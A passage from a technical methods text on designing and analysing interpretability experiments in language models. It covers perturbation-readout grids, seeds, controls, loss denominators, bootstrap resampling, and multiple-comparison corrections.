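Dividing by a baseline can also magnify errors. Li and colleagues prove that if direct logit attribution's estimates of the effects of ablation and patching are off by at most ε, its prediction of their combined removal and recovery score is off by at most ε divided by the size of the count effect. The count effect was 0.239 when all the Bs came first and 3.184 when the order was random, so an error of 0.05 could change the predicted score by up to 0.21 in the first case but only 0.016 in the second.

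Ji and colleagues took several steps to avoid choosing a comparison that happened to look good. They used six of the 154 checkpoints to choose settings and the other 148 to calculate their statistics over the course of training. For their study of pairs of components, they named a primary and a secondary statistic before the main analysis. They extended sampling runs only when convergence checks failed, regardless of the estimates.

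### Shared seeds and matched controls

Scoring the same draws with both readouts removes much of the random error from the comparison. In the one-weight example, every draw's A score is exactly one fiftieth of its L score, so even ten draws would give the right ratio.

Comparing the rows is harder because each row uses different draws. With 1,000 independent draws per row, the ratio of the two averages has a standard error of about 6%. The researcher can avoid this error by using the same 1,000 standard normal numbers for both rows, dividing them by √5001 to draw by L and by √101 to draw by A. The ratio is then 49.5.

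Shared seeds help less when the two runs soon diverge. In the reward-model experiment, Wang and colleagues paired each reweighted model with an original model trained from the same seed. Over five pairs, the standard error of the gain on Hard was 1.2 percentage points. Treating the runs as unpaired gives about the same standard error, based on the two sets' standard deviations of 1.2 and 2.5. Pairing did no harm, but it didn't remove the need for more training runs.

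Reusing seeds can also correlate the errors in two runs, so the formula for independent errors no longer applies. When Ji and colleagues compared the joint estimate for the eight first-layer heads with the sum of the separate estimates, they added the standard errors, which gives an upper bound on the standard error of the difference whatever the correlation. The gap between 3.90 and 4.14 was still 5.7 times this bound.

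If every cell uses the same inputs, a quirk of those inputs may affect all four results. Repeating the whole design on a fresh batch guards against this. Ji and colleagues did so for 33 components, using new strings and new random directions. The curvatures followed almost the same course through training as before, with a rank correlation of 0.997.

A random control should match the perturbation in every respect that could produce the effect even if the claim were false. A control for a set of heads should have the same number of heads in the same layers, and one for an erased subspace should have the same number of dimensions and preferably remove the same variance. Ji and colleagues also studied 43 pairs of components from their bracket circuit, testing whether each pair's interaction under small changes to the two outputs rose and fell during training along with its interaction when both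 components are ablated. After controlling for curvature, the model's loss and the training step, the median correlation over training was weak, at 0.14 to 0.16 in three new batches. It was only 0.05 for 43 control pairs with the same types of component and the same distance between layers.

A readout also needs a control. If one readout covers only closing brackets, the researcher can score the same number of randomly chosen positions to see whether any subset of that size would give a similar result. In a sampling experiment, she can also add a third row in which the draws depend on neither loss, as Gordon and colleagues did by setting nβ to zero.

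### The design applied to closing brackets

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether predicting closing brackets constrains a head in Pythia-1B less than predicting every token does. She studies the head's roughly 2.1 million weights. For both sampling and scoring, she can use the KL divergence from the trained model's predictions, because it is lowest at the trained weights whichever tokens she includes.

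| | Score all tokens | Score closing brackets |
|---|---|---|
| **Draw by all tokens** | how tightly all the predictions constrain the head | how much of that damage falls on closing brackets |
| **Draw by closing brackets** | how much harm the head can do elsewhere while mostly preserving closing brackets | how tightly closing brackets alone constrain the head |

The two diagonal cells, where the same tokens determine the draws and the score, address the claim directly. The other two help explain the result. If draws based on closing brackets cause much more damage over all tokens than draws based on all tokens, the loss on the other tokens was ruling out changes that have little effect on closing brackets. If the damage is about the same, the loss on closing brackets may already rule out most of the same changes as the loss on all tokens, or neither loss may have influenced the draws. Doubling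 the multiplier, as described earlier, can distinguish these last two explanations.

The multiplier per token should be the same in both runs. One batch used by Ji and colleagues has 11,334 positions with a next token, and 5,475 of them precede a closing bracket. If the researcher averages each run's KL divergence over that run's positions and keeps nβ fixed, the brackets-only run roughly doubles the weight on each closing bracket as well as removing the other tokens. Using the total KL divergence with a fixed multiplier per token avoids this, and the scores should use the same totals.

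The multiplier also has to be large enough for the loss to affect the draws, which it wasn't in the accept-or-reject runs described earlier. For larger multipliers, Ji and colleagues drew directly from the normal distribution implied by the curvature. Each draw required one backward pass, solving a system of equations iteratively, another calculation with the curvature, and two forward passes. A researcher could make the draws once with the curvature over all tokens and again with the curvature at closing brackets, using the same random numbers for the prior both times.

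Ji and colleagues got the two diagonal cells of such a design from the run with the misleading caption. They should be able to fill in the other two by averaging their saved values, without new sampling.

### The cost of a second perturbation

The bracket experiment needs two sampling runs and four scorings. If a sampling run takes compute S and scoring all its draws once takes R, the total is 2S + 4R. Changing only the readout takes S + 2R. Scoring the same draws a second time often adds almost no compute, because one forward pass gives the predictions at every position.

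Ji and colleagues used an accept-or-reject sampler that ran four chains of 768 steps for each component, or 3,072 passes over the full set of strings. Recording an extra loss at each step added no passes, while changing the sampling loss required another 3,072 per component. They recorded four losses for all 144 components but tested the alternative sampling loss on only 18.

Applying many readouts to the same draws is a sensible use of compute, but it can distort the evidence. Ten readouts of the same draws share any flaw in the sampler, so they aren't ten independent tests. If most published studies vary only the readout, results may also seem to depend mainly on the readout because few people have varied the perturbation. Someone who wants to know whether the readout or the perturbation matters more should therefore run a second perturbation before adding a third readout.

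Scoring saved draws can take more compute than sampling them. Wang and colleagues report that estimating the covariances for their 9-billion-weight reward model took about 2,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia B200s. Their sampler processed 480 training pairs between saved draws, in 30 batches of 16. They then scored each saved draw on the whole training set of 74,508 pairs. Even if an update takes three times as much compute per pair as a forward pass, scoring took roughly 50 times as much compute as sampling.

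A new readout still required much less compute than a new posterior or a new target. The benchmark has 1,327 prompts with six responses each, or about 8,000 responses, while the training set has about 149,000, so another benchmark of that size would have added only about 5% to the scoring. A new posterior would have required scoring the entire training set again, and each new target also required training another reward model.

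Ablation doesn't have this imbalance, because altered runs take little compute and the saved logits are enough to calculate every metric. Two altered runs per prompt cover all four combinations of perturbation and metric, so saving compute is rarely a good reason to leave one out.

Reweighting can replace the second sampling run if the saved draws cover the second distribution well and the weights pass the effective-sample-size and Pareto checks. In the bracket experiment, the researcher should draw by closing brackets first and keep the same multiplier per token, for the same reason that reweighting worked from A to L but not from L to A in the one-weight example. Even in the better direction, most of the weight can end up on a few draws, so reweighting is most useful for small models or small changes in the sampling loss.

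The covariance formula from influence studies takes even less compute, but it gives only the initial rate of change. In the one-weight example, the score on L initially rises at a rate of 0.49 as the sampling loss shifts from L to A. Extrapolating that rate over the whole shift gives a final score of 0.99, whereas redrawing the samples gives 24.8.

### Weight displacement compared with ablation

In their main comparison, Ji and colleagues keep the readout fixed and change the perturbation. The readout is the KL divergence from the unaltered model's predictions at closing brackets. One perturbation moves a component's weights slightly in random directions, and the other replaces the component's output with zero. If both measure how much the model relies on a component, they should rank components similarly.

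At the end of training, the rank correlation across all 144 components was 0.64. It was 0.51 among the 128 heads and 0.80 among the 16 MLPs, so the agreement wasn't just due to MLPs having larger effects than heads.

They also tested whether the two measures change together during training. For each component, they correlated the changes in the two measures between adjacent checkpoints, controlling for the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median correlation was 0.51, and 97% of components had a positive correlation.

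Much of this agreement could come from changes that affect the whole model. To check, Ji and colleagues compared each component's curvature with the median ablation effect across all components and with the ablation effect of another component chosen at random. They repeated the analysis with a third perturbation, which scales a component's output slightly up or down.

| Small perturbation | Same component's ablation | Model-wide median ablation | Another component's ablation |
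|---|---|---|---|
| Random displacement of weights | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Slight scaling of output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A component's curvature follows the model-wide trend almost as closely as it follows the component's own ablation effect. The agreement of 0.51 is therefore weak evidence that changes in curvature reveal which component is becoming more important. Some of the agreement seems specific to the component, because for 82% of components, curvature matched the component's own ablation effect better than it typically matched another component's.

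Scaling the output slightly tracks the component's own ablation much more closely than random weight displacements do. This isn't surprising, since ablation scales the output all the way to zero, while random displacements alter it in many other ways. The readout is the same in both rows, so the difference between 0.51 and 0.97 comes from the kind of perturbation.

The final correlation between weight displacement and ablation fell from 0.64 on artificial strings to 0.16 on natural text. This change of text affects only the readout for ablation, because the inserted value is always zero, and almost only the readout for weight displacement, because the draws stay close to the prior whichever text the sampler uses. The correlation was still only 0.19 when Ji and colleagues reduced each output by 1% instead of removing it, so the strength of ablation doesn't explain the low correlation. However,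 the natural text had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, so its component rankings are less certain.

The result also depends on how the weights move. Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison with the equal absolute displacements described earlier instead of the proportional ones.

| Correlation with ablation | Artificial strings | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
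| **Proportional displacements** | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| **Equal absolute displacements** | 0.86 | 0.56 |

Equal displacements agree better with ablation on both kinds of text, but we can't conclude from these four correlations that they are less sensitive to the change of text. The correlation falls on natural text by 0.48 in the first row and 0.30 in the second. However, statisticians usually compare correlations after applying the inverse hyperbolic tangent, which stretches differences near 1. On that scale, the falls are 0.60 and 0.66, so equal displacements no longer have the smaller fall.

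### The cells that each claim needs

Some claims can be tested with only one row or one column of the two-by-two grid of perturbations and readouts. Testing whether the effect of changing the readout depends on the perturbation requires all four cells. Testing a claim about training requires newly trained models, because posterior draws sample only models close to an existing one.

| Claim | Cells needed | Bracket example |
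|---|---|---|
| Which outputs a perturbation affects | One row: the same draws with both readouts | Draw by all tokens, then score all tokens and closing brackets |
| Which component matters for an output | One column: the component and matched random controls with the same readout | Ablate the head, random heads from its layer, and the head together with possible backups, then score closing brackets |
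| What the data constrain | The diagonal: each loss both draws and scores, with the other two cells to explain any difference | Draw and score by all tokens, then draw and score by closing brackets |
| What training would change | One column with retraining as the perturbation: models trained on the original and altered data, with the same readout and several seeds | Train with and without extra bracket strings, then score closing brackets |

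## Scaling, reuse and selection errors

An experiment can include every cell needed to support its claim and still mislead if the researcher divides by the wrong number, counts the same evidence twice, or tries many readouts and reports the strongest.

### Denominators in a masked loss

A masked loss adds up the loss at the scored tokens and divides the sum by a count. For one batch of bracket strings used by Ji and colleagues, that count could be the 5,475 positions before a closing bracket, the 11,334 positions with a next token, or all 16,256 next-token slots in the array that stores the strings, including many slots that hold only padding. Their SGLD loss divides by 16,256.

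In a readout, this choice only changes the units, so the ranking of components stays the same. Comparisons between texts are less reliable because the share of scored tokens differs. The natural text has 177 scored brackets in an array the same size as the one for the artificial strings, so equal damage per bracket would look about 31 times smaller on the natural text.

Changing the denominator of a sampling loss also changes the draws, much as changing the temperature would. Ji and colleagues used an nβ of 1.77 in the SGLD sweep, which, with their denominator, is equivalent to using an nβ of 0.60 with the loss averaged over closing brackets.

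In the one-weight example, class A makes up half the tokens, so dividing its total loss by the number of all tokens, instead of the number of class A tokens, gives w²/4 instead of w²/2. If the sampler uses this halved loss, the precision of the draws (one divided by their variance) falls from 101 to 51, and the standard deviation of w grows by about 40%.

| | Score A | Score half of A |
|---|---|---|
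| **Draw by A** | 0.495 | 0.248 |
| **Draw by half of A** | 0.980 | 0.490 |

Halving the loss in both places only lowers the estimate from 0.495 to 0.490 here, because the loss still outweighs the localization. When the localization dominates, as in the accept-or-reject runs in Pythia-1B, halving the loss roughly halves the estimate. The small change here therefore doesn't show that the denominator is harmless in general.

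Averaging over the scored tokens in each batch weights tokens unequally when their number varies between batches. If one batch has 10 scored brackets and the next has 40, each bracket in the first counts four times as much as one in the second. Dividing every batch's total by the same constant avoids this. The researcher should also report the multiplier per scored token, since nβ alone doesn't show how strongly each token affects the draws.

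### Dividing by a small baseline

The removal score that Li and colleagues use for attention heads divides by the count effect, which magnifies errors when that effect is small. They don't establish a bound on the error in their model, so suppose the measured effect of an ablation is off by 0.1. The removal score could then be off by 0.42 when all the Bs come first, but by only 0.03 when the order is random. The true removal could be as low as 0.49 in the first case, where the measured value is 0.906, and as low as 0.83 in the second, where it is 0.866.

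To save compute, Li and colleagues reuse cached calculations and accept readouts that differ from those of a full run by up to 0.002. A count effect is the difference between two readouts, so errors of this size could shift the score by 0.4 if the count effect were 0.01. They therefore check the scores as well as the readouts.

Percentages for single prompts are especially fragile. In the John-and-Mary task, Miller and colleagues found a few prompts on which the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the full model's logit difference. If a circuit recovers 87% on 99 prompts and 20,000% on one, the average is 286%. Dividing the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's prevents one prompt from dominating, but it hides how much the results vary across prompts, so the researcher should also plot the raw differences.

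A researcher should report the raw effect alongside any normalized score and decide in advance how small a baseline is too small to divide by. She can keep the cases below that threshold by setting a minimum denominator, which changes the definition of the score, or exclude them, which changes the set of cases the average describes.

Li and colleagues left out weak cases when they compared heads selected on letter prompts with heads selected on ordinary language. Their *transfer ratio* is the first set's score on ordinary language divided by the second's, after subtracting the scores of matched random heads from both. They calculated it only if the count effect was at least 0.01 and the denominator was above 0.05. In GPT-2, nine of twelve conditions qualified, and three of those nine were still too unstable for a confidence interval. The average ratio of 0.438 covers only the nine qualifying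 conditions, and we don't know how including the three excluded ones would have changed it.

### Many scores from the same draws

Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 values of w by L and scores each one on L, A and B. This gives 3,000 scores from 1,000 independent draws. All three scores are multiples of w², so if the average of w² is 5% too high, all three results are 5% too high. Each result has a standard error of about 4.5%. Treating the scores as 3,000 independent measurements would wrongly reduce this to 2.6%.

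Real readouts are rarely so closely related. If m readouts have equal variances and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 + (m − 1)ρ) / m

times the variance of one readout. For ten readouts with a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.55, whereas ten independent readouts would give 0.1. Adding readouts can never bring it below ρ.

Successive draws from a chain are also correlated, and the effective sample size can differ between readouts. Of the 405 comparisons by Ji and colleagues that passed the convergence check on the sampled loss, only 329 passed on every readout they recorded. Each readout needs its own check, because in the other 76 comparisons a researcher who checked only the sampled loss could have reported a readout that hadn't converged.

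Taking more draws reduces only the error that comes from sampling weights. It doesn't measure how the result would vary on other text, and it can't correct for a chain that has moved too far from the trained weights.

### What to resample in a bootstrap

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the data with replacement and recalculating the result, often 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the recalculated results forms the 95% confidence interval. The resampled units must be independent, but the rows in a results file often aren't.

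| Data | What the rows contain | Unit to resample |
|---|---|---|
| Random weight displacements | 256 altered models | 128 forward-and-backward pairs |
| Letter prompts in random order | 96 prompts at each count | low-count and high-count prompts built from the same random order |
| Letter prompts in a fixed order | the same prompt 96 times at each count | none, because there is only one distinct pair |
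| Ordinary-language reports | two opposite questions about each set of reports | pair of states, then sets of reports with both questions |
| Training trajectories | 148 checkpoints for each component | blocks of neighbouring checkpoints |

If 24 distinct prompts each appear four times, resampling the 96 rows separately makes the interval about half as wide as it should be. With one prompt repeated 96 times, the interval has zero width. Li and colleagues report the count effect with all Bs first as 0.239 ± 0.000 over five runs. The zero shows that the computation is repeatable but doesn't measure how the effect varies across prompts.

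They therefore give no interval for prompt sampling in the three fixed orderings. With eight heads, their search beat a simple ranking by attribution in all four orderings, by 0.006 to 0.039 on the average of removal and recovery. The 0.039 gain came from the random ordering and has an interval of 0.015 to 0.065.

Each bootstrap repetition should use the same resampled units for every cell. If a prompt appears twice in the resampled ablated runs, it should also appear twice in the unaltered and patched runs. Otherwise the interval does not account for the pairing that made the comparison precise.

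Pairs that share a component can also share errors. Of the 43 pairs of components that Ji and colleagues studied, 28 join two of the same eight first-layer heads, so one unusual head among them would affect at least seven pairs. They resampled the same blocks of checkpoints for every pair, which preserves this dependence. They also repeated the analysis leaving out one component at a time, and the weak median correlation described earlier never fell below 0.10.

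### Reporting the strongest of many readouts

If a perturbation has no effect on any of 20 independent readouts, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass a test at the 5% level. Selecting the largest effect also inflates its reported size. The largest of 256 independent readouts with no true effect will lie, on average, about 2.8 standard errors above zero.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for multiple comparisons. The 2025 paper reproduces the error in BERT with random weights by testing many combinations of layer and principal component for a correlation with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. Some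 correlations are significant at the 5% level, but none remain significant after the correction.

The simplest such correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's version applies this lower threshold to the smallest p-value and slightly looser ones to the rest. Both limit the chance of even one false positive to the same level, but Holm's finds more real effects. For a long list of candidates, it may be enough to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings.

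*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this for sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of many features. It uses knockoffs, artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations but contain no additional information about the label. A feature counts as a discovery only if it outscores its copy by a large enough margin. This limits the share of false discoveries to 10% on average over repeated studies, but a particular list of 129 discoveries could contain more than 13 false ones. The paper therefore slightly overstates the guarantee when it suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of their 129 discoveries are false.

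The researcher can also choose a readout on one set of prompts or draws and report its value on another. If the second set is new, the reported value doesn't benefit from the chance variation that favored the readout during selection. Li and colleagues generated separate batches for selecting and evaluating heads, but in the fixed orderings both batches contain the same prompts, so the split doesn't remove the selection bias there.

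A held-out readout tests whether perturbations chosen with one readout affect another that played no part in the choice. Choosing examples after seeing the results makes it easy to pick a flattering one. Li and colleagues avoided this in their scan of 256 answer pairs by fixing the list before measuring any responses, so the scan's low pass rate is informative.

### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

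Counting tests is impractical when each step of a search depends on the previous step. Li and colleagues choose up to 12 heads from a pool of 48, which contains about 70 billion possible sets of 12. Instead of counting tests, they run the whole search with meaningless labels and measure what it finds.

1. Match each prompt with 50 Bs to the prompt with 150 Bs built from the same random order.
2. Swap the "low" and "high" labels in each pair with probability one half, keeping duplicate prompts together.
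3. Repeat the entire search, including the attribution ranking and the choice of heads.
4. Score the chosen heads on evaluation prompts with shuffled labels.
5. Repeat this B times and count the number of trials, c, that score at least as high as the real search.

The p-value is (1 + c)/(B + 1). Shuffling only at step 4 would not account for the advantage the search gains by fitting noise. The final score must also be unnormalized, because shuffling brings the count effect close to zero and dividing by it would produce very large values.

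The test requires at least eight distinct pairs, so only the random ordering qualified. The real search scored 2.69, and none of 99 shuffled searches matched it, which gives a p-value of 0.01, the smallest that 99 shuffles can produce. Holm's correction leaves it unchanged because there was only one test.

The result rules out the possibility that the search found these heads by fitting noise, but it is weak evidence that they are the best ones. The unnormalized score can't exceed the size of the count effect. If 96 pairs each have an effect of about 3.2, random swaps typically leave an average of about 0.3, so a shuffled search has almost no chance of reaching 2.69. Heads that captured only a third of the real effect would probably have received the same p-value. The comparison with random heads from the same layers is better evidence that the chosen heads are unusual.

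Shuffling can also correct for choosing among readouts. Suppose a researcher ablates a fixed set of heads, tries 256 readouts and reports the one with the largest effect relative to its standard error. After each shuffle, she recalculates this ratio for all 256 readouts and records the largest. Comparing the real maximum with these maxima accounts for the number of readouts and their correlations. Twenty shuffles can give a p-value just below 0.05, whereas testing each readout separately with Bonferroni's correction would take at least 5,119 shuffles. If she ablates the heads with zeros, she can do all this with the saved logits.

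Shuffled labels can't show whether an effect comes from training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also trains a sentiment probe on the random BERT, and the probe's accuracy is better than chance. Shuffling the labels would destroy the link between words and sentiment, so this probe could easily pass a shuffled-label test. Finding out what training added still requires the comparison with an untrained network described earlier.
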